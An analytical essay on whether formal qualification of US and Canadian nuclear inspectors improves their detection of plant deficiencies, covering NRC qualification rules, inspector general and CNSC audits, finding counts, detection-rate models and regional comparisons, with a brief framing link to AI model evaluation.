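# Does formal qualification improve nuclear inspection? The evidence, and what it implies for AI evaluators

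## How nuclear inspectors are qualified and what would show that it works

Nuclear regulators train, examine and certify inspectors before letting them inspect alone. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its inspectors earn a certificate, a formal qualification, by completing set training and passing an examination for one type of inspection. The certificate does not show whether being qualified makes inspectors find more problems.

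It is hard to tell whether formal qualification improves nuclear inspection, because certificates are recorded but missed problems mostly are not. A missed problem is a deficiency that an inspector could have found during an inspection but did not record. It may surface years later, when equipment fails or someone else looks in the same place, or never. Calculating the detection rate, the probability that an inspection finds a deficiency that is present, would require knowing how many deficiencies were present, and nobody does. Whether qualification helps is now also a question for people who evaluate AI models, who also search for faults without knowing how many there are. Most of the nuclear evidence is American, because the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which independently audits and investigates the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes its reports.

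### Who inspects, and what they record

The NRC stations each resident inspector permanently at one nuclear power plant, and its policy is to keep at least two at every operating site. Plant staff see these inspectors more than any others. Resident inspectors tour the control room, read operators' logs and the plant's own fault reports, and work through routine inspection procedures. Specialists from four regional offices visit, alone or in teams, to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Headquarters staff join them when a region is short of staff.

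Residents are taking on specialists' subjects as the specialists start to visit less. In the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff proposed changes that, with cuts the agency had already made, would reduce direct inspection at a two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. Residents would help with inspections of engineering, security, emergency preparedness and the sites that store spent fuel in dry casks. The commissioners who head the agency approved the plan in March, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), with a further cut to engineering inspection. Staff had wanted the 175-hour engineering team inspection every year, but the commissioners chose every three years.

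A finding is a deficiency or violation that an inspector identifies and the regulator records. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), an inspector who notices a problem asks whether the licensee (the company that holds the plant's licence) failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. If both answers are yes, the problem is a performance deficiency, and the inspector must decide whether it is minor. Licensees must correct minor violations too, but inspection reports usually omit them. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding and gets a colour for its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high.

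The NRC gives some violations a severity level instead of a colour. It does this when a violation was wilful, impeded the NRC's oversight or had actual safety consequences. Level IV is the lowest level above minor. The NRC also uses severity levels for spent fuel storage sites, because the colour scale doesn't cover them.

The NRC also records who found the problem. Its *Issue Screening* (2026) classifies a finding as "self-revealed" when an obvious failure, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or a broken pipe, reveals the problem before the licensee or an inspector spots it. Self-revealed findings are the closest thing in the records to a list of missed problems, but the list is a poor one because in many cases no inspector may have looked at the part that failed, or the fault may have been undetectable until the part failed.

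The criteria for deciding whether a deficiency is minor or more than minor changed on 18 May 2026. A deficiency now generally needs some actual impact to become a finding, and a loss of safety margin that leaves a system operable counts as minor. Inspectors may also drop an ambiguous issue if it could be no worse than Green and would take considerable effort to resolve. They will probably record fewer findings as a result, even if they notice as many problems as before.

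### From trainee to certified inspector

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) describes qualification as initial training, then an examination, usually oral, and then further training. Chapter 1245 of the NRC's inspection manual, *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), sets the rules for reactor inspectors.

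Initial training combines self-study, classroom courses and practice on the job, and should take no more than 24 months. The trainee records it in three qualification journals: one basic, one for general inspection skills and one for a technical field. The first self-study activity in the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025), on the agency's history and organisation, takes about 11 hours and ends in a discussion with the supervisor, who signs a card. The next allots eight hours to the NRC's websites and has no evaluation criteria. The trainee then goes into a plant for six on-the-job activities, such as touring the control room with a qualified inspector or practising an inspection and writing up the findings. Most classroom examinations have a pass mark of 70 percent. A trainee who fails one studies the weak material again and resits that part. Courses without an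 examination require only full attendance and completed class work.

After several months, the supervisor can grant an interim certificate. Basic-level inspectors may carry out limited parts of inspections under detailed supervision, but the NRC does not expect them to reach conclusions alone.

To qualify fully, a candidate must go before an oral board of at least three people, including a manager. The candidate's immediate supervisor may not chair it. For about two hours, the board asks how the candidate would apply their knowledge to situations in the field. The NRC tells boards to keep technical questions few and to avoid long tests of recalled facts. The board can recommend the candidate, ask the candidate to work on weak areas and return, or advise against a second attempt. A regional administrator or a director then decides on certification. The board is a reasonable test of judgement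 and of understanding the inspector's role, but it does not measure how well a candidate detects problems, since someone who can explain very well how to follow up a corroded valve may still fail to notice one.

The NRC uses a different process to certify operator licensing examiners, who test the people who run reactors. These examiners must give a complete operating test while a certified chief examiner watches and assesses them.

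Inspectors stay qualified by completing refresher training for their type of inspection, along with courses on changes to procedures or lessons from recent events. If their qualification lapses, they can regain it by making up the training. New requirements do not normally apply to inspectors who qualified before the NRC introduced them, so two inspectors with the same certificate may have had rather different preparation.

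### One certificate, one type of inspection

A certificate covers a type of inspection. Chapter 1245 has 17 technical qualification journals, for areas including operations, engineering, health physics, fire protection and cybersecurity. Inspectors of spent fuel storage sites have their own journal in another chapter, 1246 (NRC, 2026, contents list), so a resident inspector's certificate does not by itself cover the spent fuel casks on the same site.

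The qualification rules allow some exceptions, however. An inspector who permanently changes type has two years to meet the new requirements and does not have to go before a second board. An operations inspector who moves to another plant has up to two years to take the course on that plant's reactor design. Supervisors may assign people outside their type after checking them against the relevant standard, and technical experts who have never qualified may assist under a fully qualified inspector.

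Experience can also substitute for training. The NRC encourages branch chiefs to accept earlier work and courses "whenever possible", provided they document the justification. A division director may require an equivalency examination as proof. The director of reactor oversight can also approve a different route to qualification by memorandum, as long as it covers the same competencies. This is sensible staffing practice, but it means that qualified inspectors differ in their training and experience, so a comparison between qualified and unqualified inspectors compares two mixed groups.

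Since June 2025 trainee resident inspectors have been able to qualify by a new route as well as the older one. The NRC based the new route on an analysis of the job by experienced and recently qualified residents. The agency's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) keeps only four compulsory courses and relies on mentors. In the fundamental and basic phases, the trainee practises each task until ready to perform it alone. A mentor then watches and records "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. Next, the branch chief watches the trainee lead a plant tour, carry out an inspection and identify potential concerns. Those who pass become apprentices, who do a resident's everyday work independently while they learn the harder parts. For the final assessment, the candidate receives scenarios 30 to 45 days ahead,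 works out what to do about each, and presents the results to a board whose members first judge the performance separately.

This is closer to the actual work than a two-hour interview is. But a mentor at a real plant does not know how many deficiencies it has, so a trainee who misses the same ones as the mentor will still meet the standard. For some tasks, the programme allows the mentor to supply the issue. The exercise then tests whether the trainee can classify and document a problem that someone else found.

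In the March 2026 decision, the commissioners told staff to train resident inspectors, as needed, in the specialist areas they are inheriting, and to set up structured refresher training for all regional inspectors. They also asked staff to consider a formal process for periodically assessing whether inspector training works, using feedback from inspectors and comparisons with other regulators. Feedback may well reveal dull courses and gaps in knowledge, but inspectors cannot report problems they missed. By 28 August the manual had changed little. Chapter 1245 was still dated June 2025 in the NRC's contents list, and the only one of its appendices with a 2026 revision was the journal for operator licensing examiners.

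### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence that qualification works is a record that it took place. The NRC monitors its programme at least annually through board results, feedback forms and comments from the regions. It also tracks how many inspectors are fully qualified. It rated this measure yellow for 2025 and blamed that year's government shutdown (*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, 2026). The rating means that too few inspectors were fully qualified, whether or not qualification improves their work. The OIG's 2025 audit provides the same kind of evidence, since its stated objective was to judge how the agency manages, tracks and monitors its qualification programmes. Such evidence can establish whether a rule was followed, and gaps in the files are a reason for worry, but it doesn't show how well inspectors detect problems.

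Reviews after a missed problem provide better evidence because they start from a real failure. A good review can trace a mechanism, such as an inspector failing to check something taught in a course they had not taken. But a review that looks only at failures has no comparison group. If inspectors without the right certificate carry out a third of all inspections, they will account for about a third of the missed problems even if the certificate makes no difference, so reviewers will keep coming across them. Hindsight also makes a gap in training easier to see and to blame.

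Comparing the findings of differently qualified inspectors supplies the missing group. The snag is that a count of findings mixes three quantities:

*findings = deficiencies present × detection rate × share of detected deficiencies that become findings*

Only the middle term is of interest here, and the comparison isolates it only if the other two are equal for both groups, which they often are not. For example, suppose two inspectors each visit a site with 20 deficiencies. The qualified inspector detects 60 percent of them and judges half of those worth recording, which gives 6 findings. The unqualified inspector detects only 40 percent but records 80 percent of those, which gives a higher count of 6.4.

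The NRC's regions used to differ widely in how many Green findings they recorded, and the gap was widest in 2013. The agency responded with guidance and training, delivered in 2015, on what counts as more than minor. NRC staff name these as one of many reasons Green findings then declined. Between 2015 and 2020, findings that inspectors identified fell far more steeply than self-revealed ones, although the pandemic explains the low point at the end. The training seems to have reduced the number of findings by changing which problems inspectors judged to be more than minor, so anyone who used the count to measure skill would conclude that training had made inspectors worse. Comparing qualified and unqualified inspectors at the same site over the same period deals with part of this problem, but leaves open whether the qualified inspectors had more experience or more hours to spend.

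The best evidence comes from tests in which the assessors already know what flaws are present, so they can score every detection and false alarm. In performance demonstration, a form of qualification used for ultrasonic examination, examiners search specimens whose flaws only the assessors know. Passing shows that a person can detect flaws, but not that training taught them to. Showing that requires testing people before and after training, or giving trained and untrained people the same test. An examination may also raise the standard of a workforce merely by turning weak candidates away, which is a real benefit but not an effect of training.

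Test rooms are also not much like plants. Candidates know that they are looking for flaws, and the specimens contain only the kinds of flaws that the test designers thought to include. Weld inspection can be tested this way. But resident inspectors spend much of their day deciding which log entries or remarks at morning meetings to question, and there is not yet an equivalent specimen for testing whether they can recognise a badly run maintenance programme.

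## What audits of qualification records establish

Since 2021 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (OIG) has published at least four audits covering staff qualifications. Three each cover one type of inspection: nuclear material accounting in 2021, small research reactors in 2024 and cybersecurity in 2026. The other, from September 2025, covers the agency's qualification programmes as a whole. The OIG began that audit because its earlier work had repeatedly found similar problems. That work included a 2023 inquiry into resident inspectors in Region II, the Atlanta office, who had inspected spent fuel storage sites without the right certificate.

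In all four audits, the OIG found gaps in how the NRC trains its staff or tracks their training. It did not show in any of them that these gaps had led inspectors to miss anything, although it came close in 2021.

### Missing records

For the 2025 audit, the OIG chose 148 people whose posts required a specific qualification and looked for proof that they had it. The auditors found a record for 85 of them (57 percent) in the NRC's training database or document archive. They asked division directors about the other 63. The directors supplied proof for 15, said 41 were still in training, and had no record for 7.

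The 57 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it was. Excluding the 41 trainees, 107 people should already have qualified, and the NRC was eventually able to document the qualifications of 100 of them. The other 7 had years of technical experience, and the OIG declined to give an opinion on whether they were qualified. The OIG did not report what work the trainees did while they trained. That omission probably matters more than the 7 missing records, since trainees made up over a quarter of the sample and held posts that required the qualification. They may have done limited work under supervision, or the whole job because nobody else was free.

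The sample is also a poor guide to inspectors. The OIG chose it by judgement rather than at random, after reading staff comments in a survey. The sample included staff from three headquarters divisions (advanced and non-power reactors, new and renewed licences, and safety systems) and the security risk analysts in the four regions. Most of the sampled headquarters staff needed a qualification for reviewing licence applications or managing projects. Resident inspectors and most regional specialists were outside the sample, so the 57 percent is not an estimate for them. The figure may not be typical of the rest of the agency either, if the comments led the auditors to the divisions with the worst records.

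One part of the audit concerns inspections directly. When a region borrows headquarters staff for an inspection, its managers have no central database of qualifications to search, so they check by email, telephone or word of mouth. An unqualified person could therefore take part in an inspection, though the OIG gave no example of this.

The audit is more informative about how the records got into this state. The NRC abolished many training coordinator posts in a downsizing project that began in 2015, and tracking qualifications became mainly the job of first-line supervisors. Division directors told the auditors that they track qualifications closely when hiring in large numbers and less closely otherwise. Offices also preferred their own systems and resisted a central one. When an NRC commissioner asked in November 2024 how many qualified licensing and environmental reviewers the agency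 had, the personnel office had to compile an answer from smaller lists held across the agency. The NRC was already centralising its records when the OIG reported.

The survey went to 1,973 people, about two-thirds of the agency, and 519 (26 percent) replied. When asked how they knew that refresher training was due, 67 percent said they reminded themselves, 25 percent said they got no reminder, and only 11 percent said they got an automatic email. Respondents could give more than one answer. These percentages are rough because most people didn't reply, but they are consistent with interviews in which managers said that branch chiefs are supposed to remind people and don't always do so.

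The OIG also asked whether respondents knew of colleagues who lacked the qualification their work required, or whose qualification was out of date. These were the survey's most useful questions about inspection quality, but the OIG published only the questions and not the answers.

### Refresher training and exemptions

The audits of particular inspection programmes add most on refresher training. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Inspections* (2024) reviewed the files of five inspectors of small research reactors, which are mostly at universities. These inspectors must meet six requirements after qualifying. For each inspector, the auditors could not verify three of them. The inspectors said they had met with their counterparts, carried out joint inspections and read up on licence changes and incidents, but the NRC had kept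 no record of this.

Some managers told the auditors that such records were unnecessary because inspectors stay proficient by inspecting, often alongside a colleague. This is reasonable, and joint inspections may well help inspectors more than meetings with recorded attendance. But the managers had no measure of how well their inspectors detected problems, so their evidence was no better than the auditors'.

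The same audit examined exemptions. The NRC can credit an inspector's earlier experience in place of a course. In one case the inspector had not used the required form, and in two cases the division director had not signed it. These look like clerical lapses, and under the current version of Chapter 1245 a branch chief can approve the credit instead. The NRC can also exempt someone from the whole qualification process, which it calls grandfathering, and here the audit found a more serious problem. One inspector had joined the research reactor programme this way, but the NRC had no document showing that anyone had evaluated the inspector's experience, so the certificate did not show whether the inspector was competent.

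For cybersecurity inspectors, the problem is the requirements themselves. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the 24 qualified inspectors had about three years' experience on average, and eight had less than one year. To stay qualified, an inspector must take part in one cybersecurity inspection every three years and attend an annual meeting. The NRC updates its advanced cybersecurity course as the technology changes, but it does not require qualified inspectors to retake it.

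The minimum of one inspection in three years is very little practice, although most inspectors probably do more. From 2026 the NRC inspects each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, which cuts the number of inspections from 27 to 19 a year. Each inspection needs two qualified NRC inspectors. If the 24 inspectors shared the work evenly, each would do about three inspections every two years. Only someone who had nearly stopped doing this work would fall to the minimum, and that person would still count as fully qualified.

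The auditors also found training that was available but hardly used. After every cybersecurity inspection, staff from headquarters and the regions hold a forum to discuss the findings. About 80 people are invited, but attendance is mostly optional, and when the auditors sat in on the forum for the Beaver Valley plant, only four inspectors had attended voluntarily. The NRC's contract for outside cybersecurity expertise also included quarterly training sessions on subjects such as inspection techniques and digital forensics, but the agency had never asked the contractor to develop them.

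### From gaps in training to missed problems

The audits use the same kind of argument. The OIG starts from a standard, usually the internal control standards of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. Under these standards, managers should ensure that staff are competent and should keep the information they need to run a programme. The OIG then shows that records are incomplete or requirements vague, and concludes that performance could suffer. In 2024 it wrote that research reactor inspectors might lack up-to-date skills. In 2025 it warned of lower productivity and morale, breaches of safety and security requirements, and a "less-informed workforce". In 2026 it expected "knowledge gaps" to make cybersecurity inspections less effective and less consistent.

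The first half of this argument is sound. The second half assumes that a blank in a training file means the inspector skipped the training, and that inspectors who skip it miss more problems. The auditors tested neither assumption. A blank may mean only that nobody recorded the training. To find out whether inspectors without the training miss more problems, the OIG would have had to compare what inspectors with and without it found, which it did not do in any of the four audits.

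In its cybersecurity audit, the OIG had some of the data needed for a rough comparison of inspectors' experience with their findings. Inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, and the OIG had information on how experienced the inspectors were. It sorted the deficiencies by year and type of cause, but not by who had found them. A comparison between inspectors would have been hard to interpret anyway. Until 2026, each team consisted of two NRC inspectors and two contractors, so nobody could easily credit a finding to one person's training. Plant operators also complained that inspectors judged the same security controls differently, and the auditors watched an inspection team and a plant's staff disagree about how to evaluate the controls. After an inspection, the forum can lead a region to change a finding's severity or overturn it. An inspector with a high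 count might therefore be good at noticing problems, be strict, or have findings that colleagues have not yet corrected.

The number of cybersecurity findings has fallen since 2022. Plants may have improved, or inspectors may have begun to miss more. The OIG noted the fall but said that new issues still emerge at each site, which suggests that many remain to be found.

At research reactors, the numbers are too small for a comparison. The OIG identified 21 findings in inspection reports from 2020 to 2022, but staff had entered only 10 of them in the NRC's inspection database, so anyone who relied on the database would have missed the other 11.

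The favourable verdicts of the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) also do not show that qualification works. The OIG called the cybersecurity programme robust, but it had defined a robust programme as one with qualified inspectors, good processes and enough resources, so it assumed that qualification was valuable. Its *Audit of NRC's Nuclear Power Plant Surveillance Test Inspection Program* (2020), which was not about qualifications, has a similar limit. Inspectors must examine between 13 and 21 equipment tests at each site every year. The auditors confirmed that they had done so, with more than 1,000 tests a year across the country, and compared the hours that inspectors had logged in two databases. Neither check could show whether inspectors had overlooked faults in the tests they watched.

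Managers should still know who is qualified. Complete records would also help researchers, who cannot compare qualified and unqualified inspectors without knowing which are which.

### Qualified inspectors who skipped the statistics

The best evidence in these audits that training affects detection comes from interviews. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Material Control and Accounting Inspection Program* (2021) covered inspectors who check that fuel factories can account for all their uranium. A factory measures its uranium with some error, so inspectors must also judge whether the factory's statistics are right. Staff told the auditors that inspectors sometimes ignored the statistical parts of inspections because they did not understand them. One inspector said that a predecessor had caught a miscalculation by checking the formula, and that other inspectors do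 not look at "those things".

That is a plausible account of how a gap in knowledge leads to a missed problem, since an inspector who cannot follow a calculation leaves it alone and misses any error in it. But when the OIG looked back on this audit in 2025, it wrote that the existing inspectors had held the qualification and that its concern had been how few of them there were. One staff member who took the statistics class during qualification said that people without a background in the subject had found it unclear. The interviews therefore support the idea that knowledge improves detection, but they also count against treating the certificate as proof of knowledge.

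This evidence still comes only from interviews. The auditors did not have a statistician check the calculations that inspectors had skipped, which would have shown whether the inspectors had missed anything. They judged the programme "generally effective", in part because violations had shown no significant trend over five years. But the count could have stayed flat either because the factories' accounts were in order or because inspectors had been passing over the same part of the accounts every year. The OIG recommended a review of the qualification guidance, which the NRC had not updated since 2014, but none of its recommendations mentioned statistics.

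The 2021 audit also shows that a demanding qualification can make inspectors hard to replace. This one could take more than two years to earn. The number of qualified inspectors available in Region II had fallen by about 38 percent between 2016 and 2020, leaving three, with two more in another division who could sometimes help. Managers assigned four people to start training, but the pandemic stopped the classes. The region still completed every inspection. If it had run short, it would have had to either send someone without the certificate or skip the inspection. A certificate that improves detection a little could easily do harm if it leads to fewer inspections.

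### The NRC's evaluations of its own training

One of Chapter 1245's three stated purposes is to commit the NRC to evaluating whether its inspector training is effective. For this, the agency relies on annual monitoring of qualification board results and feedback. After each board, the chair has 30 days to report any weaknesses in the candidate. The report leaves out the candidate's name and any minor points the candidate could look up in a few hours. If many candidates are weak on the same subject, the NRC can improve the course. The procedure includes no check of inspectors' work against a second inspection or a known set of faults.

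The agency examined inspector training and qualification more closely once, in 2016. Senior managers chose the subject for a new kind of in-depth review, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2016* (2017). A team from the regions, headquarters and the training centre read the rules and regional procedures, interviewed people and ran a survey. It looked at how the NRC decides what refresher training inspectors need, whether enough inspectors were qualifying, and whether initial qualification could be more efficient. The team concluded that the programme was "robust and effective" in giving inspectors the knowledge and skills they need.

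The team's methods could not support a conclusion that strong. Asking inspectors whether they felt prepared is useful, but their answers measure confidence and satisfaction. The team's full report is internal, so outsiders cannot see how many people answered the survey or what they said.

The review team also recommended grading criteria for self-study and qualification boards, to reduce inconsistencies. This weakens the evidence from annual monitoring too, because if boards apply different standards, a rise in the pass rate may mean only that candidates faced more lenient boards. When the NRC revised Chapter 1245 in 2018, it listed three changes it had taken from the review: more use of credit for earlier experience, practice boards for candidates, and more delegation of signing off training. It did not list grading criteria. The three changes probably make qualifying quicker and less stressful,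 but the NRC did not report any test of whether they affected how well inspectors find problems.

The other regular measure, the count of fully qualified inspectors, was green in the NRC's *Calendar Year 2016 ROP Self-Assessment Metric Report* but yellow for 2025. The change shows that the NRC has had more trouble keeping its inspectors fully qualified.

The published evaluations measure completion, examination results and opinion, but not detection. The formal assessment process that the commissioners suggested in March 2026 would probably not measure detection either.

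### Canada's audit of nuclear plant inspections

Like its American counterpart, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) formally qualifies its inspectors. *The CNSC's Inspector Training and Qualification Program* describes separate training for each inspection group. In 2016 Canada's environment commissioner, part of the Auditor General's office, examined how the CNSC managed 226 inspections of nuclear plants over two years.

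*Inspection of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), by the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, covers inspectors' work more than their training records. CNSC procedures forbid an inspection without an approved guide listing the criteria to check, but only 56 of the 226 inspections (25 percent) had one. Another 71 had a draft or pilot guide, 61 had none, and the database did not show whether the other 38 had one. Inspectors without an approved guide told the auditors that they used their professional judgement. In a representative sample of 42 inspections, the auditors found that staff had documented lessons learned for only two. Violations had been reported in 26 of the 42, and the CNSC had followed up every one.

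An inspection guide is more closely tied to detection than a training record is, because an inspector may never look at an item the guide leaves out. But the auditors did not assess the CNSC's inspection methods technically, so they could not say whether inspectors with an approved guide found more problems. They would also have struggled to reconstruct what inspectors had missed, because senior officials had decided in 2014 that staff should destroy their preliminary notes once the final report was out, and the sampled files held few completed guides or checklists. The CNSC could not show that its inspectors had examined everything they were supposed to.

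The audit, by the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, also reports that the CNSC had decided that only inspectors could lead inspections, a job that other technical staff had also done before. Comparing findings from before and after the change would have been a good test of qualification, because it might have shown whether it mattered who led. The audit treats the new rule only as one of several pressures on staffing. At every plant, inspectors or supervisors said that they had too few inspectors, or too few at the level needed, while senior managers believed that there were enough.

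The CNSC replied that the plants' annual safety ratings, international benchmarking and peer reviews showed that its oversight was effective. The ratings are weak evidence of this because inspection results are one of their main inputs. If inspectors missed more problems, the ratings would tend to improve.

The CNSC acted quickly on the recommendations. Its *Corrective Action Plan* (2017) lists approved guides for 2016–17 and 2017–18, better records of inspection planning, and a system to ensure that inspectors record lessons learned. By 31 March 2017 the CNSC considered all five recommendations complete. Its *Auditor General of Canada Reports* (2017) describes them as being about documentation. That is true of most of them, and the CNSC could complete them without finding out what its inspectors were missing.

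In the later *Joint Audit and Evaluation of the Risk-Informed Compliance Verification Processes* (2025), the CNSC's internal auditors set out to assess how effective compliance checks on power reactors were and whether the agency was measuring their performance soundly. In a similar review of another part of the agency, CNSC auditors concluded that the measures in use mostly tracked progress through planned work and were "insufficient to measure effectiveness".

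## How much inspectors differ in what they detect

The number of findings is a readily available but poor measure for a regulator that wants to assess its inspectors' work rather than their paperwork. Inspectors can become five times better at detecting problems and, a few years later, record exactly as many findings as before.

### Why better detection may not raise the count

Suppose for now that inspectors record every deficiency they detect, so that the expected number of findings is the number of deficiencies present, *N*, times the detection rate, *p*. When inspections are repeated, *N* depends on *p*, because whatever one inspector misses is still there for the next. Suppose also that *a* new deficiencies arise between inspections, on average, and that each one stays until an inspector finds it. An inspector who faces *N* deficiencies finds *pN* and leaves (1 − *p*)*N*, so the next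 inspector faces (1 − *p*)*N* + *a*. The number present stops changing when inspectors find deficiencies as fast as new ones arise, so that *pN* = *a* and *N* = *a*/*p*. Findings per inspection are then *p* × *a*/*p* = *a*, so in the long run they don't depend on the detection rate.

If a new deficiency arises at a plant once every five inspections (*a* = 0.2) and inspectors have a detection rate of only 0.1, the stock of undetected deficiencies settles at 2 and each inspection finds 0.2 on average. Training might then raise the detection rate to 0.5.

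| Inspection | Present | Found | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| First after it | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Long run | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The training has worked very well. It has cut the stock of deficiencies from 2 to 0.4, and the time a typical deficiency lasts from ten inspections to two. But someone who compared the number of findings before the training with the number several inspections later would see no change. Someone who looked only at the years after the training would see the number fall steadily, and might well conclude that inspectors were getting worse.

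The example assumes that the operator corrects nothing itself, which is unrealistic. Plants look for their own faults, and the NRC encourages them to. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), the agency does not count a Green problem against a plant that has found it and is already dealing with it. Suppose the operator fixes half of the faults inspectors miss before they return. Findings then settle at about 0.04 per inspection if the detection rate is 0.1, and 0.13 if it is 0.5. Findings now rise with the detection rate, because an inspector who misses a fault may not get a second chance to find it. If the operator fixed every missed fault between inspections, findings would be exactly proportional to *p*.

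How much we can learn about detection from a count therefore depends on how long problems last. An operator's slip during an equipment test is over in minutes, and an inspector either sees it then or misses it, but a design fault can remain for decades. One of the two Yellow findings that Uselding (2015) reported on the NRC's blog was for seals that would not have kept floodwater out of a room of electrical equipment. Such a fault can go unnoticed through many inspections.

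The detection rate also depends on both whether an inspector looks at the faulty item and whether the inspector then recognises the fault. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, senior managers at the agency once estimated that inspectors witness or evaluate about 5 percent of a plant's activities each year. If that is right, training that raised recognition from 60 to 80 percent would raise the detection rate for a typical one-off error from 3 percent to 4. The estimate is old and rough, and it probably understates the chance of catching something important, since inspectors watch far more work on emergency diesel generators than on light bulbs. Still, a certificate can't improve detection much unless the training for it also teaches inspectors where to look. It may do so, since inspectors choose many of the activities they review,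 using the plant's own fault reports and conversations with its staff.

### Telling missed violations from absent ones

The most direct way to estimate a detection rate is to have two inspectors search the same plant separately. Suppose inspector A finds 12 deficiencies, inspector B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, so B probably detects about half of the deficiencies. A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests that A detects about 60 percent. If A's 12 are 60 percent of the total, the plant had about 20 deficiencies, including about 4 that neither inspector found.

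This calculation assumes that the inspectors search independently and that all deficiencies are equally easy to find. In practice, some deficiencies are obvious to everybody, which increases the overlap and makes both inspectors look better than they are. The larger difficulty is that NRC inspectors usually divide the work at a plant or do it as a team, so they rarely produce two separate lists.

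The economist Jonathan Feinstein tried instead to estimate non-detection from ordinary inspection data. His study, *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), analysed more than 1,000 NRC inspections with a method developed in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Detection controlled estimation* (1987). The main tool is a Poisson model of the number of violations arising between one inspection and the next. A Poisson model gives the probability of each possible number of events when they occur independently at some average rate. Feinstein extended it to allow for violations that inspectors missed and violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. The study also used binary choice models, which deal with yes-or-no outcomes.

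It isn't obvious that this can be done. If violations follow a Poisson distribution with an average of *λ* (lambda), and an inspector detects each one independently with probability *p*, then the detected violations also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of *λp*. A plant with 10 violations on average and an inspector who detects 30 percent of them will produce the same distribution of counts as a plant with 5 and an inspector who detects 60 percent. Leaving persistence aside, no amount of data on one plant and one inspector would distinguish the two cases.

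Comparing more inspectors across more plants helps separate differences between inspectors from differences between plants. Suppose that inspector A records 6 violations at one plant and 3 at another, while inspector B records 4 and 2. A records 50 percent more than B at both plants, so A seems to have the higher detection rate, and the first plant seems to have twice as many violations as the second. But these counts fit detection rates of 90 and 60 percent just as well as 30 and 20 percent, so we can rank the inspectors but can't tell what share of the violations each of them misses.

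The rate at which findings decline can supply the missing information. In the table above, findings after the training exceed their long-run level of 0.2 by 0.8, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The excess halves each time because each inspection leaves half of the old backlog behind. In general, each inspection multiplies the excess by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the detection rate, so an analyst can estimate *p* from how fast the backlog clears. If findings jump when a new inspector arrives and then tail off, the analyst can also estimate how much the previous inspector had been missing. But a plant whose management was steadily improving would produce much the same decline.

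Any model of this kind depends on assumptions that cannot be fully checked against inspection data. It needs a factor that affects detection but not the number of violations, and the natural choice is which inspector visited. That choice fails if the NRC sends its strictest inspectors to deteriorating plants, because the model would then overestimate their ability to detect violations when there were more to find. It also fails if operators fix problems before a visit from an inspector known to be strict. Violations may not occur independently either, since one badly run maintenance department can cause a dozen of them. The model's "detection rate" is also the chance that an inspector both detects a violation and writes it up, not the chance of detection alone.

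Feinstein used the models to study which factors went with non-compliance, rank plants by how prone they were to violations, study how detection rates varied among NRC inspectors, and relate undetected violations to abnormal occurrences at the plants. Studying the effects of inspectors' training or experience was not among these purposes. Comparing individual inspectors gives evidence of whether they differ, but not why. An inspector who detected more might have had better training, more years in the job or a more demanding supervisor.

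Undetected violations can't be observed directly, so abnormal occurrences serve as an indirect check on the model's estimates. If plants with more estimated undetected violations also have more abnormal occurrences, the estimates probably reflect something real, although a badly run plant might have more of both anyway. The inspections also predate the Reactor Oversight Process, the system of inspections and coloured findings that the NRC adopted in 2000. Even exact estimates of how much inspectors differed in the 1980s would be a poor guide to how much they differ now.

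Researchers could use the method to test whether qualification improves detection by adding each inspector's certificates and training dates to the detection part of the model. They would need complete qualification records from the NRC, which the inspector general's audits suggest it did not have in 2025. So far the method has been used more in taxation, where the US Internal Revenue Service relies on it to estimate how much income its auditors miss.

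### Four regions with one qualification programme

The best-documented differences among NRC inspectors are between regions. GAO compared the four regional offices' findings from 2000 to 2012, when all four qualified their inspectors under the same programme. It separated low-level findings (Green findings and Severity Level IV violations) from more serious ones, which it called escalated.

| 2000–2012 | Region I (Northeast) | Region II (Southeast) | Region III (Midwest) | Region IV (West) |
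|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Low-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Escalated findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Reactors in multi-plant fleets | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

Region IV had the fewest reactors and the most low-level findings. It recorded 2.7 times as many per reactor as Region II, and 2.3 times as many per hour of inspection. GAO put the hourly gap at more than 3.5 times because it also divided findings per hour by the number of reactors. Larger regions log more hours because they have more reactors, so GAO's figure adjusts for size twice.

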